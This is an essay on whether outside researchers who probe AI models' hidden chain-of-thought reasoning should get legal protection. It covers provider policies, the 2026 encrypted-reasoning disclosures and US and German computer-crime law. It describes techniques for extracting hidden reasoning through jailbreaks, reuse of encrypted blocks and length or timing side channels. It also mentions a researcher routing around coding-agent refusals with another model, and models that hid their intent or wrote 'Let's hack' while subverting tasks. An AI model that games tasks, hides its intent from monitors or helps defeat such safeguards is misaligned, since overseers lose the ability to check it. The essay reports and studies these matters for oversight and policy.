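# Should probing the hidden reasoning of AI models be protected as good-faith research?

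## What hidden reasoning is and how people probe it

Hidden reasoning is text that an AI model writes to itself before it answers, which the company running the model does not show to the user. Engineers usually call this text the model's chain of thought. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to such models and hide the text from their customers.

Researchers outside these companies have reason to want access to a model's reasoning, because it can reveal how the model reached an answer, and sometimes that it was cheating or planning something the answer leaves out. But the companies' terms forbid users to get around the safeguards that hide the reasoning, and someone who tries risks a suspended account, and perhaps a lawsuit or prosecution. The dispute is whether researchers who probe hidden reasoning in good faith (roughly, to find and fix flaws, and with care to avoid harm) should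 have a safe harbor, which is a rule or promise that shields them from those penalties if they meet stated conditions. Several safe harbors already cover people who look for security holes in ordinary software.

### What the model writes and what the user gets

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train a reasoning model to use many tokens working through a problem before it answers. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, describes the model restating the problem, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that this reasoning is ordinary text, which the model writes into a scratchpad with markers to separate it from the final answer. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, show their reasoning.

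OpenAI tells developers to expect a model's hidden reasoning to take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. It recommends setting aside at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together when they start experimenting. Customers pay for reasoning tokens as output, and OpenAI reports the exact count with each response. If a request hits its token limit while the model is still reasoning, the customer pays for the reasoning but gets no answer.

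Customers can usually get a reasoning summary, a shortened and rewritten version of the raw text, instead of the text itself. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Anthropic gives the example of a request for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, for which the summary consists of three lines of division and the result, 21. OpenAI returns a summary only to developers who ask for one, and may require their organization to complete verification first. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, which may well be true, but a reader who has only the summary cannot check what it left out.

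Customers often get no readable reasoning. Anthropic's newer models return an empty summary field unless the developer turns summaries on, and no setting returns the raw reasoning text.

The third thing a customer may receive is an encrypted reasoning block, which is a full copy of the reasoning in unreadable form. Green's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) explains why a company would send customers reasoning it does not want them to read. Providers (the companies that run models and sell access to them) do not always store a conversation on their own servers, so the customer's software may hold the transcript and send it back with every request. The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue, for instance after pausing to run a search. The provider therefore sends the reasoning out encrypted, the customer's software returns it unchanged, and the provider's server decrypts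 it.

So the customer has a complete copy of the reasoning but no key to decrypt it. They can store the block, measure it, or post it online in a longer log without knowing what it contains. Anthropic warns on a help page that the blocks can contain private information that isn't visible in a transcript. On four of its recent models, the company's servers will read a block only for the account that created it or a linked one. OpenAI likewise discards blocks that a customer moves to another organization mid-conversation.

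Hiding the reasoning is a product decision, not a consequence of how the models work, and a provider can change it from one model to the next. *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, records that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the later Claude 4 models returned a summary.

### Why OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1

OpenAI made that decision for its first reasoning model, o1, and published its reasons on the day of release, September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. Only monitoring gets a real argument, which goes like this:

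- If the reasoning is legible and faithful to what the model is doing, the company can watch it for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user.
- That works only if the model is free to write its reasoning unaltered, so the company must not train the reasoning to follow its content policies or to please users.
- Reasoning without such training may contain things the company does not want to put in front of users.
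- So the company should hide it.

Later work supports the second step. OpenAI found that when developers apply strong supervision directly to a model's chain of thought, the model can learn to hide its intent while continuing to misbehave. The last step is weaker because it explains why a company would not show raw reasoning to every ChatGPT user, but not why the company should withhold it from a researcher who knows what they are asking for and accepts that some of it will be unpleasant.

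Competitive advantage explains that better. OpenAI did not explain the phrase, but Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took it to mean that the company did not want other developers training their models on reasoning it had paid to produce. Training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another is called distillation. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, call reasoning a far denser training signal than the final answer, since the model being trained gets the steps as well as the result.

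Later evidence supports Willison's reading. OpenAI now describes its limits on reusing encrypted blocks as "safeguards against distillation", and Anthropic enforced its own limits first on new accounts, where it sees the most distillation abuse.

OpenAI conceded in 2024 that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages. It tried to make up for some of them by training o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the reasoning in its answer, and by showing a summary of the reasoning. Willison, who builds software on top of such models, was still unhappy because he was now paying for a process whose key details he could not inspect.

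### The warnings of September 2024

Within days of o1's release, users were trying to get at its raw reasoning. 80 Level, a trade site for digital artists, reported that some used jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its restrictions. OpenAI responded with emails, which Frank Landymore quoted in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* ("Strawberry" was the model's code name). OpenAI told recipients that it had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards", and that after further violations they might lose access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning", its internal name for o1. Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* (2024) also reported the warning.

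The trigger for the emails is less clear. Some users reported getting one after using the phrase "reasoning trace" in a prompt, and others thought the word "reasoning" was enough. These were guesses by people who could not see OpenAI's filters, and Landymore relied on accounts from social media. The coverage also doesn't distinguish people who had asked a plain question from people who had tried a jailbreak. Landymore reported threats but named nobody who lost access.

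At least one recipient, Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked in the technology industry. According to 80 Level, he complained about his email on Twitter. A post on OpenAI's forum, *O1 responses constantly removed for supposedly violating terms of use*, describes a milder problem: moderation kept cutting the user's conversations short, particularly when they asked o1 to reflect on itself. This may or may not have been the same filter.

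Providers have since built defenses against such probing into their products. On six of Anthropic's models, users who try to get the internal reasoning into the visible answer may receive a refusal labeled "reasoning_extraction". The company directs developers to the summary of the reasoning instead.

### Kinds of probing and four test cases

Probing, in the broad sense, is any attempt to learn about hidden reasoning. The simplest way is to ask the model. It may refuse, and if it replies, it may be making the answer up. Green found that models under pressure would produce hidden instructions that did not exist.

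People can also infer things about hidden reasoning from its length or from how long the model takes, without trying to extract the text. Much of this information is easy to get, since OpenAI reports the token count with every response. If a model uses 400 tokens on one version of a question and 8,000 on another, it has treated the two differently, although the token counts do not show why. Green showed that length and timing can sometimes reveal part of the content too.

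Extraction means recovering the hidden reasoning text itself. That text is the best evidence of what a model was doing, but it is also what a company would want for distillation, and most of the legal difficulty comes from that overlap.

Four test cases cover the range:

- In the asking case, a subscriber asks the model, in an ordinary conversation, to show its reasoning.
- In the own-block case, a researcher experiments with encrypted reasoning blocks from their own sessions, as Green did in May 2026.
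- In the public-log case, a team recovers reasoning from logs that strangers posted online, as Panfilov and colleagues did in a paper of August 2026.
- In the competitor case, a company collects reasoning in bulk to train a rival model.

The competitor case is a control, because any proposal that protects the competitor has failed. The asking case tests for the opposite failure, which is leaving a subscriber unprotected when it is hard to see what harm they do by typing a question that the model can refuse.

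The two middle cases are harder. In the own-block case, the researcher paid for all the reasoning, and it came from their own conversations, so only the provider has an obvious complaint. The public-log case also affects other people. Those who posted the logs could not read the blocks, so they could not remove a password or a passport number from them. A team that decodes the blocks may learn private things about people who never agreed to take part in a study. It may also be the first to discover that the logs are leaking and to tell somebody who can fix it.

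The public-log team and the competitor could also be using the same technique. They differ in their purpose, the scale of the collection, and what they do with the text afterwards. A rule based only on technique will treat them alike. Distinguishing them by purpose requires someone to judge that purpose, probably before all the facts are known.

### The argument for protection

A safe harbor is justified only if outside researchers lack something important and the remedy does not have too many drawbacks. The argument for it rests on four premises, any of which might hold for one test case and fail for another.

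1. *Hidden reasoning holds safety evidence that outsiders cannot get otherwise.* The providers themselves accept that the evidence is there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose many authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, presents reasoning in human language as a unique opportunity for safety, because people can monitor it for signs of intended misbehavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The signs can be blunt: OpenAI caught models writing "Let's hack" as they set about subverting a task. The doubtful part of the premise is "cannot get otherwise", since outsiders do have summaries, and they have open-weight models whose reasoning anyone can read.

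2. *Law and terms of service deter outsiders from seeking it.* This takes more than a prohibition on paper. Researchers have to know about the rule, fear it, and drop or reshape their work because of it. The o1 emails show that a provider was willing to threaten users. They do not show that anyone abandoned a study.

3. *Access by permission does not fill the gap.* Providers can grant chosen people research access, which they can also refuse or withdraw. If the providers gave enough independent people enough of the raw reasoning, nobody would need protection for going around them. The worry is that a company then picks its own examiners.

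4. *Protection can be drawn so that it does not shelter copying or misuse.* A company bent on distillation can call itself a research group. Raw reasoning can also contain dangerous detail that the model kept out of its answer, as Panfilov and colleagues point out, so even an honest researcher who publishes too much could do damage. A workable safe harbor has to tell these people apart by conditions that someone can check, such as how much text they collected, what they kept, and whether they told the provider before they published.

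## The encrypted-reasoning disclosures of 2026

The own-block case comes from a weakness in encrypted reasoning blocks that the cryptographer Matthew Green reported to OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026. Neither company accepted that he had found a security problem. In August the larger team behind the public-log case published a much more serious version of the weakness. The team had also told the providers first, and its attacks had stopped working by the time it published.

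Coordinated disclosure, as security researchers call it, means telling the affected company about a flaw and giving it time to fix the flaw before publishing. A safe harbor would probably require this, which is fair to researchers only if companies handle reports sensibly.

### Green's experiments

Green's post, *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, describes a weekend hobby project. While setting up an AI agent, he got an error message about a signature in Claude's thinking and wondered why anyone would need to sign the thinking. He spent about twenty hours on the question, running many of his experiments through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which writes and runs programs for its user.

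Green could not decrypt any block, and both companies' servers rejected any block whose protected contents he had altered. But they accepted an unaltered block outside the session that had produced it, even when it was sent from a different account. He concluded that each company was probably using one key for all its customers' reasoning.

A server might accept a block without the model using it, so Green tested separately whether the model did. He had GPT-5.5 reason about a social security number in one session, and the same number then appeared in a new session on another account, though nobody had mentioned it there. But when he had told the model to keep a piece of information out of its answer, it mostly kept it out in the new session too. He had therefore shown that information could travel between accounts inside a block, but not that an outsider could extract what a model was withholding.

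His other experiment used only the amount of reasoning, not its contents. He gave a model a secret it was told never to reveal, then set it a task that took much more work if a particular bit of the secret was 1 than if it was 0. The visible answers were the same either way, but the length of the reasoning revealed the bit, and so did the response time. He ran 80 trials on an eight-bit secret, ten for each bit. He had planted the secrets in these tests himself, and he did not test the public ChatGPT and Claude websites.

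Partway through the work, OpenAI's Codex stopped and sent him to a company site that vets security researchers, where he had to upload pictures of his driver's license before he could continue. OpenAI then certified him as a "cyber researcher". Later he tried to use the length of the reasoning to recover the providers' hidden instructions, and both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code refused to help. He switched to Kimi 2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it complied. The refusals did not stop him, and they meant that OpenAI and Anthropic could see less of what he was doing.

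### The replies he got

Green reported both results through the companies' bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. OpenAI said it could not reproduce his findings. Green sent the company his scripts, but says he did so too late. Anthropic told him it saw no security implications in either result, though it might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green took these replies "as permission to write this post", which he published on May 29.

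Neither reply, as Green reports them, dealt with publication, so "permission" is a generous word for them. Still, Anthropic had told him his finding was not a security problem, so it is badly placed to ask him to keep quiet about it. That argument is weaker for OpenAI, because "we can't reproduce this" leaves open whether there is a problem, and the scripts might have settled that. Green could have opened a second report and waited a few weeks. He also told his readers that he was publishing partly so that someone else could try to get further, which is odd to invite while the weakness is still there.

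Anthropic's answer was reasonable given the evidence it had, and Green mostly agreed with it. But he had also recommended a precaution that did not depend on proof of harm. He argued that if reasoning is worth encrypting, an encrypted block should not work in another session or account. Neither company had applied this restriction across its models by early July, when the August team ran its tests.

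OpenAI looks worse here. It had checked Green's identity during the work, so it knew he was a real researcher, and others built on his result within about five weeks. Panfilov and colleagues are a little unfair to OpenAI when they write, citing Green, that "the providers" acknowledged no security implications. Green's post attributes that view only to Anthropic, and Google does not appear in his account.

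### What the August team found in other people's logs

Panfilov and colleagues, most of them at research institutes in Tübingen, Germany, showed that outsiders could recover the text of the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They could not check the recovered text against the originals, but its length closely matched the token counts the providers reported.

The public-log case is hard because it involves other people's data. Programmers and researchers often post the full logs of their sessions with AI agents online, for instance so that others can reproduce an experiment. The team collected 6,708 such logs from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people share code and datasets, and recovered the reasoning from all 315,320 encrypted blocks in them. Using a language model to search for private information, it found 367 items of personal information and 182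 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to online services. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything sensitive, but a log can hold many blocks, and 4.9% of the sessions leaked at least one real item.

Some of the people in those totals are fictional. Many of the logs came from benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and one benchmark gives the model an invented person with a passport and payment card. The sessions of real users are the better guide to harm. They contained 62 keys for online services, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private encryption keys, along with 130 names, 36 postal addresses and 30 personal email addresses.

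More importantly, most of the exposure came from careless posting rather than encrypted reasoning. On its broadest count, the team found 704 sensitive items in genuine sessions. Anyone who downloaded the logs could have read 640 of them in the visible text. The other 64, about a tenth of the total, appeared only in the encrypted blocks.

Users could do nothing about that tenth short of deleting the blocks. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the model may have brought these items in from its memory of earlier conversations, or that they may have stayed in the blocks after the user cleaned up the visible text. Some users leaked secrets this way while trying to be careful, because one common trigger was a request to anonymize a session. The model would respond by listing in its hidden reasoning the values it was supposed to remove.

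The team did not try to search every public log. It expects private log archives to be worse because they hold more sensitive work. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

### How the team handled the data and whom it told

Panfilov and colleagues say they did the recovery and labeling in an isolated, secure environment and deleted all the secrets as soon as the automated labeling and counting were done. Yet the paper prints an excerpt from a real log that contains a user's keys, and it masks only the last five characters of each. The team must have kept at least what it printed, and masking the whole of each key would have made the point just as well.

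The team may also not have needed to open so many logs. A random sample of 1,000 sessions would have estimated the 4.9% figure to within about 1.3 percentage points and left more than five-sixths of the logs unread. The argument for a full scan is that it finds more people to warn.

Before publishing, the team told Microsoft (which owns GitHub), Hugging Face and the affected model providers. It gave them full technical details and its preliminary findings from the public logs so that they could reduce the risk to the users concerned. These were sensible recipients, since the providers could stop the recovery and the platforms could contact users or take logs down. The paper does not list the people who had posted the logs among those the team told, so whether they ever heard depended on the companies.

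The paper advises users to remove every reasoning block from a log before publishing it if the agent has seen anything private. In a companion post for Snyk, a security company that took part in the work, Panfilov and colleagues tell anyone who has already shared such a log with its reasoning blocks intact to treat whatever the model reasoned about as breached, which in practice means changing any passwords involved.

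All the providers acknowledged the report, and the team's attacks no longer worked afterwards. According to the Snyk post, the providers largely fixed the problem by checking more strictly where a block came from, for instance by tying it to its original conversation. Green had recommended something similar in May.

The same companies moved much faster the second time, and the only reason may have been that the August report was far stronger evidence. But that report also showed that a rival could collect reasoning cheaply and in bulk, which Green's report had not. Anthropic chose to start its new limits with the accounts most likely to be distilling, which suggests that commercial protection was a major consideration. The episode does not show how quickly a provider would fix a flaw that hurt only its users.

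The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, listed the disclosure in its public database of AI incidents. The entry, *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that puts the number of exposed private items in the thousands, but the paper's highest count is 912, including benchmarks.

### What happened to the researchers

Neither Green nor the August team reports a suspended account, a threat of legal action or a request to hold back publication. The only obstacles Green mentions are the identity check and the refusals by coding agents. According to the Snyk post, providers "very quickly acknowledged and mitigated" the flaws. Its complaint is that safety researchers outside the companies normally see almost none of this material.

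This is good evidence that providers can tolerate such work, including the public-log kind, but weaker evidence of how they would treat other researchers. Green is a well-known cryptographer, and the August team had several research institutes and a security company behind it. A graduate student with one account and no reputation might get a different reception. Such cases would also be hard to find, because researchers usually don't publish papers about being frightened off by a company.

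The providers' statements since then have mostly been about distillation. On September 30, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had broken up an organized effort to extract hidden reasoning from its models. It said the operators had manipulated the models into revealing the reasoning, without breaking its encryption or accessing stored conversations. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot AI for part of the campaign. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

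OpenAI dates the earliest activity it saw to the first week of July, about five weeks after Green's post and about a month before the August paper. The operators may have read the post or found a way in by themselves; the dates fit both. If the post did help them, publishing before a fix did real harm, but OpenAI had received the same information earlier and set it aside. The August team was also running its tests in early July, so academic researchers and suspected distillers were trying to get hidden reasoning out of OpenAI's models in the same weeks.

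A third disclosure, in October, went more smoothly. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, reports that in August the security firm Xint found another way to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models that the company's earlier fixes did not cover. OpenAI confirmed the flaw, deployed a fix on October 23 and paid Xint a $6,000 bounty. Xint published its findings three days later.

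More such flaws are likely. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that encrypted reasoning can only be "semi-hidden", because the model that continues a conversation has to be able to read it. OpenAI evidently does not regard everyone who extracts reasoning as an attacker, since it announced that it had shut down one group in September and paid another, Xint, in October. Xint had reported the flaw to OpenAI and did not report training a model on the reasoning it recovered. But OpenAI made this distinction after the extraction, when it could see what Xint had done with the result.

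## Unauthorized access under computer crime law

OpenAI could choose to pay Xint and shut out the suspected distillers. Criminal law leaves less room for such discretion, because the usual offense is unauthorized access to a computer, which someone can commit with good intentions. American courts have narrowed the offense so much that a researcher with a working account is probably safe until the provider bans them. German courts have been much stricter. The leading cases concern police databases, social networks and online shops, so they apply to hidden reasoning only by analogy.

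### What the American statute prohibits

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Its most relevant provision makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. This provision covers any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, which includes an AI provider's servers.

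Under the statute, people exceed authorized access when they enter a computer with permission and then get or change information they are not "entitled so to obtain or alter". The statute does not define "without authorization". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applies the phrase to people who never had permission to use the computer, and to people who keep using it after the owner withdraws permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, so this court's rulings matter most to people who probe their models.

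A first offense carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private gain, was furthering another crime or civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. Attempts are also crimes, so a user could still be guilty even if the model refuses. A company can also sue over a violation that cost it at least $5,000 in a year, and the cost of investigating counts toward that sum. The statute exempts authorized police and intelligence work but not research. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy does not prevent companies from suing.

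### Two prosecutions that worried researchers

Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, downloaded millions of articles from JSTOR, a library of academic journals, over the network of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2010 and early 2011. His Harvard fellowship entitled him to use JSTOR, and MIT let guests onto its network. But when JSTOR and MIT tried to block his laptop, he changed its network addresses and later connected it inside a wiring closet. Prosecutors eventually charged him with thirteen felonies, many of them under the CFAA. He killed himself in January 2013, before the trial, so no court decided whether he had broken the statute.

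Andrew Auernheimer's case was closer to security research. In 2010 an associate of his wrote a script that guessed iPad serial numbers, and AT&T's website returned the owner's email address for each correct guess. They collected about 114,000 addresses, and Auernheimer gave them to the news site Gawker. A jury convicted him and a judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. In 2014 an appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. The court remarked that nobody had shown the script got past a password or any other barrier in the code, but it did not rule on the point.

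Researchers could learn from these cases what prosecutors were willing to charge, but not what the law meant. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that merely testing a system in a way its terms of service forbade might violate the CFAA, and that the risk depended on where in the country the case arose.

### How the courts narrowed the offense

The Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually called *Power Ventures*, is still the most important ruling on bans. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks onto one page. In December 2008 it began a promotion that sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network address, and Power switched addresses and carried on. The court held that Power violated the CFAA only after it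 received the letter. Breaking a website's terms of use does not create liability "without more", but once an owner has explicitly revoked permission, neither technical tricks nor a third party's help excuses continued access.

Researchers brought *Sandvig v. Barr* because they feared prosecution under the CFAA. They wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms forbade. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington held that breaking those terms would not violate the CFAA, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer needed protection from prosecution under the law. The ruling favored researchers, but a trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

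The Supreme Court took up the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a license plate in a police database for money. His job gave him access to the database, but department policy limited its use to police work. The Court reversed his conviction 6–3. Cooley's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* quotes the central passage, in which the Court held that the offense covers people who enter parts of a computer that their access does not cover, but not those with "improper motives" for obtaining information already available to them. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test because a person either can or cannot enter a system or an area within it. The Congressional Research Service explains that the government's reading would have let terms of service set the limits of the crime.

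But in a footnote to *Van Buren*, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can count too. The law professor Orin Kerr, who had urged the Court to count only technical barriers, wrote on Lawfare that another footnote seems to make authentication (checking who a user is) the test. The digital rights group EFF found it odd that the Court left the question open, because most of the opinion points toward technical limits. Project DISCO, a technology policy blog, suggested that contracts might bind insiders, including the parties to a commercial transaction, while outsiders would have to get past a technical barrier to break the law. That reading is bad for researchers, since a paying customer who has accepted the provider's terms would be an insider.

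The next year, the Ninth Circuit ruled on the collection of public data in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022). hiQ Labs, an analytics company, had collected public profiles from LinkedIn, which told it to stop and then blocked it. The court sided with hiQ at a preliminary stage, reasoning that a website open to everyone has no barrier to access. The National Law Review's *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* quotes the resulting rule that people act without authorization when they get around a computer's general rules on access, "such as username and password requirements". Researchers could now collect public pages with much less fear of the CFAA, even after the owner objected. Later in 2022, however, the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the dispute ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

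The newest ruling is about who counts as accessing a computer. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out, and then sued. In August, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) because, on the evidence so far, the user accessed Amazon's computers, not Perplexity. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. It left the ruling in place in September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

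The Ninth Circuit's ruling should help people who publish probing tools more than people who run them. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) notes that the court distinguished *Power Ventures* without overturning it, and in a comment there the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress meant to criminalize people for using such an AI assistant. But they never decided whether anyone lacked authorization, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out.

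### Whether a paying customer has passed the gate

A subscriber who asks a model to reveal its hidden reasoning has an account and a password, and so is authorized to use the service. A provider would have to argue that the hidden reasoning is a separate area, closed even to customers, and that the subscriber entered it by typing a question.

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, comes closest to making that argument. He compares jailbreaks to SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and gets back records the site meant to withhold. He argues that in both cases the user deliberately gets around a restriction in the code to obtain information, and that it makes little difference whether the information was stored or the model generated it on the spot. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) rejects this view,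 calling the hacking label "a stretch" because phrasing a request cleverly does not bypass a code restriction or fake a password.

Kilovaty was writing mainly about harmful content, but his analogy fits hidden reasoning better than it fits his own examples. Hidden reasoning exists on the provider's server and the provider withholds it, whereas a model asked for bomb instructions writes them rather than fetching them from a closed folder. The analogy is weaker when it treats a model's refusal as a barrier, because a refusal is a trained tendency that can change with the wording of the request and involves no check on who is asking. Kilovaty cites Kerr's distinction between a "real barrier" and a "speed bump", and concedes that it is difficult to apply to AI.

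A plain question is not a bypass on either view, so asking a model about its hidden reasoning should be safe. Jailbreaking it is less certain to be safe, though a court that applied the rule of lenity would probably not convict. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) is more cautious and warns that developers could use the CFAA to sue researchers for accessing models in unintended ways, though it acknowledges that the legal analysis is complicated.

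Lying to the model adds a risk of liability for fraud. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that researchers who test a model's restrictions may feed it false information, as in the "Grandma jailbreak". The CFAA has a separate fraud offense, but it applies only to someone who intends to defraud and obtains something of value. A subscriber who falsely claims to work for OpenAI out of curiosity is an unlikely target, much less likely than a competitor who does so to obtain training data.

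### Whether encryption is a second gate

Green's experiments needed the provider's server, but some of the work in the own-block case does not. A researcher who stores a block, measures it, or tries to decrypt it on their own laptop is not entering anyone else's system. A California trial court took a similar view of a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to its users, according to the Ninth Circuit's Perplexity ruling.

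Encryption resembles a gate in that it is a technical measure rather than a promise, and it keeps the customer from reading the text. It fits *Van Buren* less easily because the gate in that case closes off part of a computer, while an encrypted block is stored on the customer's own machine. Green sent the server an unaltered block from a valid account, and the server accepted it.

The provider also had ordinary reasons to let its server accept blocks outside the exact conversation that produced them. For example, Panfilov and colleagues note that customers branch a conversation, shorten a long one, or switch to a cheaper model partway through. Using a feature the provider had left open is hard to describe as breaking through a gate. But the August team went further than Green, because it recovered text that the provider was withholding from everyone. A court could treat that text as a closed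 area however the team reached it, which is probably the best argument a prosecutor would have against extraction.

The fixes have made that argument stronger. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that the server reject a block if the account recorded in it differs from the account sending it. Anthropic already restricts blocks by account on some models. Such a check is authentication, and defeating it is much closer to getting past a password. So the same experiment may carry more legal risk now than it did in May, including for anyone who wants to test whether the fixes work.

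The public-log team could safely download its logs under *hiQ*, since anyone could read the pages. Recovering the reasoning raises the same question about encryption as before, except that the blocks came from strangers' accounts. The strangers' privacy has little bearing on that question, because the offense depends on access to the provider's computer. Trying one of the passwords the team found would have been a fairly clear case of unauthorized access, because the team would have been entering someone else's system without permission.

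California's computer crime law may be stricter than the federal one. In *United States v. Christensen*, the Ninth Circuit read it to cover someone who logs in with a valid password and then takes or uses data improperly. A researcher who is safe under *Van Buren* could still face a claim under California's law.

### When a warning or a ban closes the gate

The emails that OpenAI sent to o1 users in 2024 probably did not revoke anyone's authorization, because OpenAI only threatened to do so. An order to stop asking about the model's reasoning restricts how people use the model. The Ninth Circuit held in a 2012 case, which it later cited in *Power Ventures*, that a person who violates a restriction on use does not exceed authorized access.

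A provider can change a researcher's legal position by suspending their account. A researcher who then opens a second account, or borrows a colleague's login, is doing roughly what Power did when it switched IP addresses. *hiQ* is little help, because it concerned pages that anyone could read without an account. Carrying on would be a serious risk even if an automated filter had closed the account by mistake. The technical half of a safe harbor, the promise to leave researchers' accounts open or restore them, is therefore more important than it looks.

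Under *Van Buren*, a company that collects reasoning to train a rival model has the same defense as a researcher until the provider bans it, because motive is no longer part of the test for exceeding authorized access. Its purpose still matters for the sentence, because acting for commercial advantage raises the maximum to five years. If the company keeps creating accounts after a ban, it falls under *Power Ventures*. The violation is then evading the ban, and the statute does not address the copying itself.

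### German law and the Modern Solution case

Section 202a of the German Criminal Code protects data rather than computers. It punishes anyone who, without authorization, gains access to data not meant for them by overcoming special protection against unauthorized access. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. In the Modern Solution case, the courts required very little for a measure to count as protection.

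Modern Solution made software that connected small online shops to large marketplaces. In 2021 a freelance programmer, working for one of its customers, found that the software contained a password for a database holding the details of about 700,000 shoppers. Every customer's copy contained the same password in plain text. Scherschel reports in *Federal Constitutional Court rejects appeal in Modern Solution case* that the company was uncooperative when the programmer raised the problem, so he took it to a blogger. Modern Solution closed the security hole and reported both of them to the authorities. Police searched the programmer's home and took his work equipment.

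A local court in Jülich threw out the case because it found that the data had no effective protection. A higher court in Aachen disagreed, ruling that a password was enough. In January 2024 the Jülich court convicted and fined the programmer, even though he was analyzing the software for a customer who had received the password with it, and even though he said he had only opened the file in a text editor. He lost his appeals, and in September 2025 the Constitutional Court declined to hear his complaint and gave no reasons.

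The German courts punished the programmer for accessing the data rather than for publishing the flaw, so Scherschel is a little off in concluding that publishing a security flaw in Germany can be a fatal mistake. The Aachen court said the programmer could have avoided liability by stopping as soon as he realized he could see other people's data. Instead, he took screenshots to document it. This rule is hard to work under because researchers need some evidence of a flaw to get anyone to fix it, but it does favor taking small samples.

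A subscriber who asks the model a plain question about its hidden reasoning should still be safe in Germany, because they bypass no protection. Green's experiments look safe too, because he planted the secrets himself and the length of the reasoning was not protected. Extracting text from one's own encrypted reasoning blocks is riskier. The Jülich court considered protection sufficient if it was "not easy for everyone" to get around, and encryption easily meets that standard. The researcher could argue that the reasoning came from their own conversation, but the provider produced the text and chose to withhold it. The programmer's similar argument failed, even though his client had received the password with the software.

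The public-log case carries more legal risk. The August team went through every block it had collected from strangers' sessions instead of stopping when it first saw private data. Its best defense might be that the people who posted the logs had made the data public, though they couldn't read it themselves. A conviction would be possible under the reasoning of the Modern Solution courts. The competitor would be liable on the same grounds if it extracted the text in Germany, and the researchers' better motives would probably affect only their sentence.

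Publishing the tools is somewhat safer. Section 202c covers programs for committing such offenses, but the Constitutional Court (BVerfG) limited it in *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009) to programs whose purpose is to commit a crime, so it does not cover a tool that someone could merely misuse. Even so, heise online's *Modern Solution* reports that a prosecutor cited the programmer's use of a decompiler, a common tool for analyzing software, as evidence of dishonest intent.

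German prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim to bring a case under section 202a, unless they see a special public interest in it. Modern Solution complained, while the AI providers acknowledged the August team's report and fixed the flaw. The team's legal position in Germany may have depended more on that reaction than on the statute.

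## Breaking digital locks under copyright law

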